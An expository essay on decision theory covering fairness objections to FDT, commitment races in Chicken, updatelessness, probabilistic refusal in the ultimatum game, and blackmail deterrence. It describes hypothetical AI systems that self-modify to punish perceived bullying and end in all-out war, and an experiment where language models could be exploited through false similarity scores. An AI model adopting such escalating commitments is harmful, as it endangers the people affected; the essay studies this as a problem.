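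Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, whereas Carl and Eve may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare Fiona's result with Carl's result in a different game, where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they do not know a principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

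In Dai's population, the UDT agents mostly meet partners who make the same choice they do, while Carl mostly meets partners who cooperate whatever he does. Nobody can tell which theory anyone else follows, so nobody rewards or punishes anyone for following one. A defender of UDT could still call the comparison unfair and put Carl among copies of himself, where he would get only 4. But requiring every agent to play mostly against its own kind would exclude the cases in which UDT agents do worse.

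A reader of Schwarz's blog proposes another test. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice gave Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She explains that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend if she made this request, and that she would have paid only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because the $11 he has left is more than $10. If he follows CDT, he keeps the full $20, because Alice based the payment on FDT's recommendation and not on his own behaviour. The reader considers this fair by any normal definition, since Alice treats Fred the same way whatever theory he follows. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the CDT follower's payment depended on something other than his own behaviour.

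Schwarz objects that the definition of fairness used to defend FDT is tailored to it, because whether a problem counts as fair rests on what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If it means that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. FDT does well in many fair problems only if dependence includes the link between a function and a prediction of its output, and the theories disagree about whether that link should guide choice. When one reader compares thought experiments to software tests and says that FDT passes them all, Schwarz replies that someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

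In a discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critic jokes that FDT already loses in the actual world, where academic philosophers will think you silly for adopting it. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly dismiss this, since it penalises people for their theory rather than their choices. Procreation and Dai's population are harder to dismiss because they contain no such penalty.

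### When the theory changes the prediction

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Sjölander (2026) avoids the word "fair" by specifying exactly what to compare. A hypothetical policy-maker can get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education. The best theory is the one that would give people the highest average utility if everyone followed it. Which theory is best is then an ordinary causal question about the effects of teaching a theory.

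Sjölander first considers problems in which a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it recommends. In these problems, if people's beliefs about those acts are accurate, CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone act alike, including EDT. Newcomb's problem may not be one of these problems, because teaching people a theory could also change what the predictor expects of them.

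Let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large sum, and Δ the amount by which teaching everyone CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT gains people the small sum but costs them Δ × *z* on average, so it does better than EDT when

Δ < *x*/*z*

With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.1%. The same condition applies to FDT and any other theory that makes everyone take one box, provided that the predictor treats all such theories alike.

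The predictor's accuracy alone does not determine whether teaching people to one-box makes them richer. If she relies on age, sex and education, the teaching may leave her predictions unchanged, in which case everyone loses $1,000. If she reads their brains and is right 99% of the time whatever they have learned, Δ is 0.98 and one-boxing gains them $979,000 on average. If subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, Fiona starts to take one box at the same threshold. But Δ is an ordinary causal effect that someone could in principle measure by experiment, and it requires no counterpossibles.

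Causal decision theorists can therefore agree, without giving up two-boxing, that schools should teach one-boxing when Δ is large. The policy-maker's test also ranks theories differently from the engineer's. Sjölander's model assumes that people act independently, but one can apply the same test to the prisoner's dilemma above. Everyone gets 7 if they all follow UDT and 4 if they all follow CDT. A policy-maker should therefore promote UDT, even though an engineer adding a single unrecognised agent to a population of UDT followers should give it CDT.

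### Telling language models that they are similar

Followers of UDT can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if they have reason to think their partners will choose as they do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether such information affects large language models. They told nine models how similar each was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level.

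When nobody mentioned similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

In their written reasoning, the models usually appealed to their own gain and seldom to the players' joint welfare. Some treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as Eve would. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like Carl, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence. The experiment does not distinguish EDT from FDT, since both recommend cooperating with a close enough copy. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also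 responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a defector could exploit them by obtaining an undeserved high score.

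## Two drivers in a game of Chicken: the race to commit first

Fiona's refusal keeps blackmailers away because they study her policy before deciding whether to threaten her. But a blackmailer may also follow UDT and choose a policy in advance. The best policy by the blackmailer's prior might then be to ignore how victims decide. The game of Chicken shows what can happen when both sides choose their policies in advance.

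Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Each driver's best reply is therefore to do the opposite of what the other will do. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window commits herself to going straight, so she gets 4 as long as the other driver notices in time and cares only about what happens next.

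Suppose instead that each driver has to settle on a policy before learning anything about the other, and that each driver's prior gives an 80% chance that the other will swerve. The expected payoffs are:

Straight: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

Swerve: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

Both drivers commit to going straight, and they crash. Each did what was best by her prior, but they get nothing when they could have had 3 each. Neither swerves when she sees the other car hold its course, because an updateless driver keeps to her policy whatever she observes. They also crash with any other two priors that each give the other driver more than a 50% chance of swerving.

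The drivers avoid the crash if they run the same decision function and know it. Fiona would see that if the function outputs "straight", both cars go straight, so she would swerve. She would swerve even if she only suspected that the other driver runs her function. Let *s* be the chance that the other driver does, and suppose that drivers who don't run it swerve 80% of the time. Going straight is then worth (1 − *s*) × 3.2 and swerving is worth *s* × 3 + (1 − *s*) × 2.6, so she swerves whenever *s* is above one in six. The drivers crash only if they think they reason differently, as a blackmailer and her victim well might.

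### The commitment races problem

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the general difficulty with agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts, and so don't care whether someone's past malice created the options they now face. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and give in to anyone whose threat is credible. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, since a child who hands over his lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow. But it may not when the stakes are high enough.

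Among agents like these, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, so each wants to commit before learning what the others have committed to. This makes careful thought risky. If a driver spends another minute predicting her opponent's choice, she may find that he has already committed to going straight, and her best reply is then to swerve and get a payoff of 1. Had she committed a minute earlier, he might have been the one to swerve.

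Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both do better if they keep passing for a long time, but each would rather stop just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

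Agents who commit early do so with little knowledge. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then, to defend themselves, modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up in an all-out war.

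People seldom get into such wars, but they also find it hard to make irrevocable commitments, whereas a program can alter its own code. Kokotajlo says he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about updatelessness, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. He is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks they might be, because so much could be at stake.

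A commenter objects that a commitment achieves nothing unless the other side learns of it, so a driver gains nothing by throwing away his steering wheel if the other is blindfolded. Kokotajlo replies that wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment. The wearer binds herself to act on her prior, hoping the other driver will see the blindfold and adjust. If her prior is 80%, she goes straight, so two blindfolded drivers with that prior crash. Schelling's advice to be unavailable for messages has the same limitation, because it protects a victim only if the threatener has not already stopped listening.

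### What "earlier" means without a clock

If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, both drivers can see it and agree on when it happened. Agents who only reason about each other have no such event to observe and may not exist at the same time. Yet Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the extension of commitment races "into logical time" as an unsolved problem.

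Demski explains logical time with a game of chess. You consider moving your bishop, imagine playing on and losing, and decide against the move. The game on the board now depends on the imagined one, so it comes later in logical time. Similarly, an agent who predicts another's choice and responds to the prediction makes her choice logically later than his, regardless of who acts first by the clock. If a blackmailer studies her victim before writing, her decision whether to write comes logically after the victim's refusal. Demski offers the notion as an aid to intuition, not as a formal definition.

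In Chicken, choosing second is a disadvantage, because the first driver can choose to go straight and count on the other to swerve, which is then the best reply. In other situations, choosing second is often an advantage. The second player wins at rock-paper-scissors, and a general benefits from knowing the enemy's plans when the enemy doesn't know his.

In a 2009 exchange with Yudkowsky, Dai considered a driver with enough computing power to simulate her opponent completely. The weaker driver can't simulate her, but he can work out that she will give the best reply to whatever he does, so he goes straight. She simulates him, sees that he will go straight, and swerves. He gets 4 and she gets 1, so Dai asked why the theory should produce "stupid winners".

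The stronger driver might decline to use her extra power. But Dai observed that if the two agents reason alike, the other may also decide to think less, which brings back the crash. An opponent who can't simulate her may also distrust her. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, nevertheless proposed that agents should refuse to simulate the other side until they have committed. Four days after posting it, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left a weaker claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

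UDT, as described so far, keeps an agent's observations from changing how it ranks policies. To stay early in logical time, an agent must also keep some results of its own calculations from changing that ranking. In one version of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit can treat odd and even as equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, as before. Once it has calculated that the digit is odd, it will pay only if it still ranks policies by the probabilities it had before the calculation.

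The output of another agent's program is the same kind of fact as the digit. If a driver ignores such facts, nothing she works out about her opponent can make her swerve. But an agent that ignored everything it had calculated would choose its policies using a very naive prior.

### Which facts to respond to

In *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), Soto argues against the hope that very capable agents will escape these races by being updateless. An agent that lets its action depend on some fact can adapt to that fact, but anyone who can influence or anticipate the fact may exploit the dependence. The agent can prevent this by making its action independent of the fact, but it may then drive into a car that was never going to swerve.

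An agent can also be *partially updateless*, responding to some kinds of information but not others. For instance, it might use whatever it learns about physics but ignore what it learns about other agents' commitments. The difficulty is deciding which kinds to respond to. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve the problem. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, other agents regain their leverage; otherwise, the agent has made the decision from its prior.

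Even when both drivers follow UDT without error, the outcome therefore depends mostly on their priors, which UDT doesn't specify. A driver whose prior gives the other a 40% chance of swerving expects 1.6 from going straight and 1.8 from swerving, so she swerves. Two drivers like her get 3 each. If she meets a driver whose prior is 80%, he goes straight and gets 4, while she gets 1. Two drivers with priors of 80% both go straight and crash.

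Soto also compares updatelessness to a risky bet. Suppose a driver with the 80% prior is right about the population and plays ten such games against different opponents. She averages 3.2 a game, but has only about an 11% chance of never crashing. If a crash stops her from ever playing again, drivers who swerve may outlast her. But drivers who always swerve may lose most of what they have to those who don't, so Soto doesn't think it is clear which kind would survive longer.

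One of Soto's readers suggests that an agent could update on its calculations but not on its observations. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would still pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging, but not in the version about pi once it had calculated the digit. Soto doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of information sharply. He also points out that other agents may still ignore their calculations to gain an advantage. In Chicken, an agent that followed the suggestion would calculate that a fully updateless opponent was going to go straight, and would swerve.

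Yudkowsky objects that Soto makes updateless agents sound afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent learns freely and responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted, so knowledge shouldn't harm it. Soto accepts this description but says his argument never depended on agents refusing to learn. The past self still has to decide which responses it wants, and two past selves with different priors may want responses that conflict.

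### Changing one's mind about the prior

Another defence of UDT is that its followers don't need to rush into commitments. An agent can wait until it meets a threat, use all the intelligence it has by then to work out what it should have committed to beforehand, and do that. Kokotajlo asks how much of its present knowledge the agent should use when it imagines that earlier choice. If it uses its knowledge that people will threaten it, it may conclude that it should have committed to giving in. If it ignores too much of what it knows, it may carry out commitments that it now knows to be foolish.

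*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) examines this difficulty in a version of Chicken where a predictor moves first and a driver called Alice sees his move. A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy and gives the best reply. If she would go straight even on seeing him go straight, he swerves, and with the payoffs above she gets 4. If she would swerve, he goes straight and she gets 1. But some predictors are "crazy" and go straight whatever her policy is. Let *c* be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Going straight is worth (1 − *c*) × 4 and giving way is worth 1, so going straight is the better policy as long as *c* is below 75%. (This is the condition for refusing a blackmailer, with a demand of 3 and damage of 4.)

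Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor could be crazy. She adopts the policy of going straight, and then sees the predictor coming straight at her, which she had thought impossible. She now thinks of crazy predictors for the first time. A *closed-minded* agent would keep to its original policy. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had thought of this possibility, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. This differs from updating because Alice only corrects an omission in her prior, and doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence that he is crazy.

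If her corrected prior makes *c* 80%, going straight is worth only 0.8, so she swerves. This seems sensible, but a normal predictor can foresee it and go straight because seeing him do so will make her think of crazy predictors. She then ends up with 1. A closed-minded Alice would have got 4 from him, though she would have crashed into a crazy predictor. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always both follow the policy that is best by its corrected prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. Its authors prefer following that policy and accept that such an agent will sometimes lose to a manipulative opponent.

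Another defect of closed-mindedness is that a plan may call for an action that turns out to be impossible, leaving the agent without guidance. But other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent could therefore have a reason to close its mind early.

### Would capable agents race?

Yudkowsky doubts that rational agents would race to commit first. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he says that such races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when presented with an apparent commitment. He would refuse an unfair demand just often enough that making it gains nothing, however early the other side had committed to it. He says he invented timeless decision theory because he didn't believe that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He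 recommends the same suspicion of any theory in which whoever moves first in logic takes nearly everything, especially if the winner is the one who can think less.

He had argued in 2009 that if both players want to move logically first, probably neither will. This is persuasive when the players are alike. Fiona's calculation with *s* supports it, since a one in six chance of facing her own function is enough to make her swerve. The argument is less persuasive when the players started with different priors or different ideas of fairness. In the later discussion, Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing what a solution would have to look like.

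Dai is less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he doesn't know how to turn what Yudkowsky says about one game into a general decision theory. He finds it just as plausible that everyone will try to win these races as cleverly as they can. Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to cope, but he isn't sure that the AI systems people build will be among them.

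One of Soto's readers makes a more definite proposal, which is to choose a policy that makes the other side's best response lead to a fair outcome. The obvious fair outcome here is for both drivers to swerve and get 3. A driver could therefore swerve if her opponent will swerve, but go straight 26% of the time if he has committed to going straight. Committing then gives him an expected 0.74 × 4 = 2.96, slightly less than the 3 he would get by swerving, so he will swerve if he looks at her policy before choosing his own. She loses little by resisting, because against a committed driver she expects 0.74 instead of the 1 she would get by always swerving.

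Whether this prevents the crash depends on what the drivers expect of each other. Suppose a driver believes that 80% of others resist in this way and 20% have already committed to going straight. Committing is worth 0.8 × 2.96 = 2.37, and resisting is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 2.55, so she doesn't commit. If she believes instead that the 80% would swerve whatever she did, committing is still worth 3.2. Kokotajlo likewise says that the incentive to commit to aggressive policies reverses if an agent expects to meet many others with defences against exploitation.

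Soto has two doubts about the proposal. First, once a driver knows that the other will go straight, she can only lose by going straight herself, so she seems to need some attachment to fairness for its own sake. (A follower of UDT would reply that she is following the policy that was best by her prior.) Second, it is unclear whose idea of fairness counts. A driver on the main road may think she is entitled to 4, and may have committed to punishing anyone who tries to hold her to 3. Resisting only some of the time at least limits the damage. If she always goes straight and the other driver resists 26% of the time, they crash in about a quarter of their meetings, whereas two fully committed drivers would crash every time.

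### The threatener's side of the argument

A threatener can reason in the same way as a target who refuses to pay. If she gives up whenever a target seems stubborn, targets have a reason to be stubborn, so she may do better to adopt a policy of threatening everyone and carrying out every threat. One of Kokotajlo's critics concludes that it would be wrong to dismiss such a threatener as stupid. Punishing a target who refuses gains her nothing at the time, but she committed to it because the policy looked profitable in advance, which is also why Fiona refuses.

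Each side therefore chooses between a *responsive* policy, which adjusts to what the other side will do, and an *unresponsive* one. With the stakes of Mechanical Blackmail and a threatener who predicts perfectly, the four combinations are:

| | Threatener looks first and threatens only payers | Threatener threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays if threatened | Target pays $1,000 | Target pays $1,000 |
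| Target always refuses | No threat | Both lose $1,000,000 |

With these stakes, each side should be unyielding only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will yield. Always refusing does better than paying if more than 99.9% of threateners look first, and threatening everyone is profitable, as before, if more than 99.9% of targets give in. Fiona's own policy is responsive, because she pays a threatener who clearly threatens everybody.

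The replies to the commitment race are as useful to a threatener as to her target. Yudkowsky says that a capable agent wouldn't let an earlier commitment dictate its choice, but a threatener can likewise refuse to let the target's earlier commitment to refuse dictate hers. The fair-response proposal depends on some idea of what is fair, and a threatener may believe that the target owes her the money. Kokotajlo accepts that commitments to exploit others and commitments to resist exploitation both reward whoever makes them first. He suspects that other differences between the two kinds of commitment favour fair and cooperative agents, but is far from confident that these differences are large enough to remove the problem.

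One difference is how much each side stands to lose, and it can favour the threatener. In Mechanical Blackmail, publication ruins both her and the target, so she has as much reason as he does to fear a clash. If carrying out the threat cost her only $100, threatening everyone would be profitable once about 9% of targets paid. Refusing every threatener would still make sense for the target only if he were 99.9% sure that they look first.

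## The ultimatum game: refusing often enough to deter

A target can refuse just often enough to make threats unprofitable, rather than always paying or always refusing. The driver who resists a committed opponent 26% of the time does the same. This idea comes from work on the ultimatum game, which two players play once. An experimenter offers them $10. The proposer suggests how to divide it, and the responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything.

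Suppose the smallest possible offer is $1. Carl (CDT) and Eve (EDT) both accept it, because refusing would only cost them $1. A proposer who knows this offers them $1. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, explains that an updateless responder does much better against a CDT proposer who can predict her. Her best policy is to refuse anything below $9, so the proposer has to offer her $9. But an updateless proposer could just as well settle on never offering more than $1, and the two would be in a commitment race. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has formally derived a solution, but he suggests a rule.

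### A rule for low offers

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts every lower offer, proposers who can predict her will never offer $5. If she refuses every lower offer, she gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks her fair share is $4.99. Yudkowsky's responder therefore accepts a low offer with a probability just small enough that the proposer expects to get slightly less from it than from offering $5.

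An offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6 if the responder accepts. Since 5/6 of $6 is $5, she accepts just under 5/6 of the time. If she accepts 83% of the time, the proposer expects $4.98 and she expects $3.32.

In general, let *S* be the sum to divide, *F* the share that the responder considers fair for the proposer, and *q* the amount he offers her. If she accepts with probability *p*, he expects *p* × (*S* − *q*). This is less than *F* when

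*p* < *F*/(*S* − *q*)

Yudkowsky keeps *p* below this limit by raising the fraction to the power 1.01, which also makes the proposer's expected gain fall slowly as his offers get worse. The table compares the limit with how human subjects behaved in an experiment Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Limit on acceptance | Responder's expected gain at the limit | Human acceptance | Proposer's expected gain against humans |
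|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse very low offers much more often than the rule requires, but they are lenient about $4. Subjects who scored well on a test of careful reasoning accepted $4 92% of the time, so a proposer would earn $5.52 on average by offering it, compared with $4.95 by offering $5. People are also far more likely to accept $2 when they know that the experimenter prevented the proposer from offering more. A simple dislike of unequal shares would not explain this, and Yudkowsky thinks it makes people look like agents who consider how others reason about them.

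A responder may need to refuse more often than the formula suggests if the proposer can't tell her from more compliant people. Yudkowsky gives the example of a responder who accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, so that each offer earns the proposer $4.90 on average. Other responders accept them 90% of the time, which raises the average to $6.30. If more than one in 14 responders are the more compliant kind, a proposer earns more by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5.

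*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) finds a similar benefit in an economic model where a responder sometimes must vote on a proposal without knowing what it contains. Committing to reject some of these proposals makes her better off, because the proposer then moderates his proposals more often. In some examples the proposer gains too.

### The $9 rock

The rule can also protect a proposer from a stubborn responder. If a robot refuses every offer below $9, Yudkowsky would offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, just under 5/9. The robot then receives at most $4.95 on average, so its designer would have done better to build one that accepts $5.

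*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a similar opponent to argue that no decision theory does best in every problem. (LDT, or logical decision theory, is Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes FDT and UDT.) In its symmetrical version of the game, both players name a sum at the same time. Each gets the sum they named if the two add up to $10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The opponent is a rock with "$9" painted on it.

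Take any agent X. If X always asks for $1 when it faces the rock, then the rock does better against X than a copy of X can, because the rock earns $9 and the copy averages at most $5. If X sometimes asks the rock for more than $1, it averages less than $1 against the rock, while an agent that always asked for $1 would get $1 every time.

An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule is in the second position. It asks for $1 just under 5/9 of the time and averages about 55 cents, so it gives up about 45 cents to keep the rock's average below $5. Whether this is worth doing depends on how the rock got there. One commenter points out that a rock has no use for money, so either somebody put it there to collect the $9 or it is part of the natural environment. Refusing may discourage people from placing rocks but has no effect on nature. Yudkowsky therefore says one should not reject a field because it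 yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

The agent therefore has to tell placed rocks from natural ones, and anyone who wants $9 has a reason to make a placed rock look natural. Another commenter calls the game unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because X treats a natural rock differently from an agent that has turned itself into one. The post's author replies that followers of a theory can reasonably expect to play against each other, so a theory's defenders shouldn't exclude such games.

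### Paying most blackmailers

The same method works for threats. Let *g* be what the threatener gains if the target pays, and *L* what she loses by carrying out the threat if he refuses. If he pays with probability *p*, her expected profit from threatening him is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

She loses money on average when

*p* < *L*/(*g* + *L*)

In Mechanical Blackmail, where *g* is $1,000 and *L* is $1,000,000, the limit is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%, so the target can deter her by refusing slightly more than one demand in 1,001. (This figure and the comparisons below are a new calculation, not a published result.)

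Suppose he leaves a margin and refuses one demand in 500. Threatening him then costs the blackmailer $1,002 on average. If she threatens him anyway, his expected loss is 0.998 × $1,000 + 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,998, compared with $1,000 if he always paid and $1,000,000 if he always refused.

Partial refusal therefore makes mistaken threats much less costly. If payers always receive the demand, refusing one demand in 500 is better than paying as long as fewer than a third of the people with that policy receive it, whereas outright refusal is better only if fewer than 0.1% of refusers do. Partial refusal would also help Fiona with the mixture of blackmailers that made her pay everyone. If one blackmailer in 500 threatens unconditionally and the rest can be deterred, she loses about $6 on average by refusing one demand in 500, compared with $1,000 if she always pays.

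Using a random draw to refuse one in 500 demands does not answer Schwarz's objection to FDT, because a target who refuses still has to accept ruin to avoid paying $1,000. Carl would ignore the result of the draw and pay, unless he had handed the decision to a machine he could not override.

### What the threatener has to know

The target's refusals deter a blackmailer only if she knows roughly how often he refuses but can't predict whether he will refuse a particular threat. If he decided using a computer's random number generator and she could calculate its output, she would threaten him only when he was going to pay. He needs something like the truly random coin that Fiona buys in Death in Damascus.

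He also has to estimate *g* and *L*. If he thinks publication would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 when it would cost her only $100,000, he will set his limit at 99.9% instead of 99.0%. He will then refuse one demand in 500, and she will make about $798 per threat.

A blackmailer who cannot tell her targets apart responds to their average refusal rate. If half of them always pay and the other half refuse one demand in 500, she meets one refusal per 1,000 threats and loses an average of $1 per threat. If slightly more of them always paid, threatening everyone would become profitable, and those who sometimes refuse would be threatened too.

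Even a blackmailer who could find out all this may choose not to. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues against the common claim that capable agents can solve bargaining problems by committing to fair demands and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. Such a policy works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side observes it and gives the best response. But the other side may also prefer a policy that doesn't adjust to its opponent's, as in the game of Chicken.

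Defenders might reply that capable agents will all reach the same conclusion. DiGiovanni answers that agents who share a decision theory can still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they notice and what kinds of opponents they have met, so their choices may be only weakly linked. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because a wider range of opponents will accept fair demands, but considers the usual arguments for this overstated.

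Partial refusal still limits the damage when a blackmailer doesn't adjust, since in Mechanical Blackmail only one threat in 500 then ends in disaster.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

Two players who both follow the rule in good faith can still waste money. Suppose the proposer thinks he deserves $6 and offers $4, while the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts 5/6 of the time, the most the rule allows, he gets $5 on average, she gets $3.33, and they lose $1.67 of the $10. If each thinks they deserve $9, the proposer offers $1, the responder accepts only one time in nine, and they lose $8.89 on average. The loss is small only if their ideas of a fair split are similar.

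*Probabilistic Negotiation* stresses that these refusals are not meant as retaliation, since a low offer may be an honest mistake. But the responder can't correct the mistake by adopting the proposer's idea of fairness, because if she did this whenever they disagreed, proposers would have a reason to claim more.

An earlier version of the rule does not use randomness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. The first agent considers 12 each fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. The first should not accept that split, because the second would then profit from a self-serving idea of fairness. But the first can accept an outcome where it gets 10 and the second gets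 11. Both then do worse than under either idea of fairness, but better than if they never cooperated. *Cooperative Oracles* gives a formal version in which each player has a set of outcomes that it does not regard as exploiting it.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should instead receive exactly what the other thinks he deserves. In the $10 example, the proposer would get $5 and the responder $4, so they would waste only $1. But neither player's demand would then affect his own payoff, so a player who slightly preferred the other to do badly could claim nearly everything without losing anything. Yudkowsky's rule makes excessive claims at least slightly costly. He says he proposed it after Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and remove the incentive to lie about one's preferences.

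Yudkowsky also described a procedure for reaching a compromise. Each side lists outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself and also increasingly bad for the other side, and they settle where the lists meet. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Clippy that expects its opponent to back down and does not much mind a fight. Clippy refuses to take part in the procedure because agreeing would assure the opponent that there would be no fight, which would make it safer for the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

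### Threats that cost almost nothing

Partial refusal works well in Mechanical Blackmail because publication would ruin the blackmailer too. The table shows what happens when she would lose less by carrying out the threat, with the demand still at $1,000 and the target's potential loss still at $1,000,000.

| Threatener's cost | Limit on paying | Target's expected loss at the limit if threatened anyway |
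|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 99.9% | $1,998 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $500,500 |
| $100 | 9.1% | $909,182 |
| $1 | 0.1% | $999,002 |

As the threatener's cost approaches zero, the rule becomes almost the same as refusing outright, with almost the same risks. The target can improve his position by making the threat more expensive to carry out. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000. Bob must pay less than a third of the time to deter her, and at that limit he would lose $7,000 on average if she threatened him anyway. Now suppose Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she carries out her threat. Her cost rises to $2,500 and his possible loss to $11,000. He can then pay up to 71% of the time, and his expected loss if threatened falls to $3,857.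 This requires him to be willing to press the button even though doing so only makes him poorer.

If carrying out the threat would benefit the threatener, no rate of refusal makes the threat unprofitable. Schelling would call such a threat a warning. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (1995), Shavell and Spier find that in a game with a fixed number of periods, the victim of such a threat pays nothing and the threatener carries it out. If the game has no fixed end, the victim may keep paying, because the prospect of further payments gives the threatener a reason to hold back.

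### Threat or hard bargain?

The formula for threats is the ultimatum rule with the assumption that the fair outcome is the one without a threat. Compared with publication, the blackmailer gains *L* if she never makes the threat and *L* + *g* if the target pays. Substituting *L* for *F* and *L* + *g* for *S* − *q* gives the limit *L*/(*L* + *g*).

A different baseline can justify extortion. Suppose publication would cost the blackmailer $100 and the target $1,000,000. If they treat publication as the starting point, an agreement saves them a total of $1,000,100. Dividing this equally would require the target to pay the blackmailer $499,950, so a demand for $1,000 would seem generous. A comment in *Duller blackmail definitions* objects that the natural way to divide the gains is for the blackmailer to destroy the compromising letters and ask for nothing, and that demanding any money is greedy.

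*Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise says that extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure, and distinguishes them by a default option. One possible default is what each agent would do if it were just maximising its own utility. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, the default is roughly what happens if the other agent does nothing. A blackmailer offers two options, both worse for the target than the default, while in normal bargaining the default is worse than what is on offer.

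This works for a used car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. If the buyer refuses to pay more than $5,300, he is driving a hard bargain, but the owner can still keep her car. It is harder to apply when two people trade food for water and will both die unless they agree. *Extortion and trade negotiations* asks whether an outcome that both would always avoid can be the default. Negotiators also try to move the default in their favour, for example by saying they would like to help but their president is crazy.

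Another test for extortion is whether the target would be better off if others knew that he would refuse. A blackmail target would be, but someone offered a trade usually would not. But a responder in the ultimatum game could get $9 from a CDT proposer by being known to refuse anything less, so by this test an offer of $5 would count as extortion. If the baseline is that she accepts whatever he offers, her own policy is also a threat, because refusing $4 costs her $4 and the proposer $6.

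*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the relevant test may be whether a practice benefits the average agent. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if they would not help by default, but most people have reason to support the law. This test could help a society decide which threats to permit, but it does not give two strangers a baseline they must both accept.

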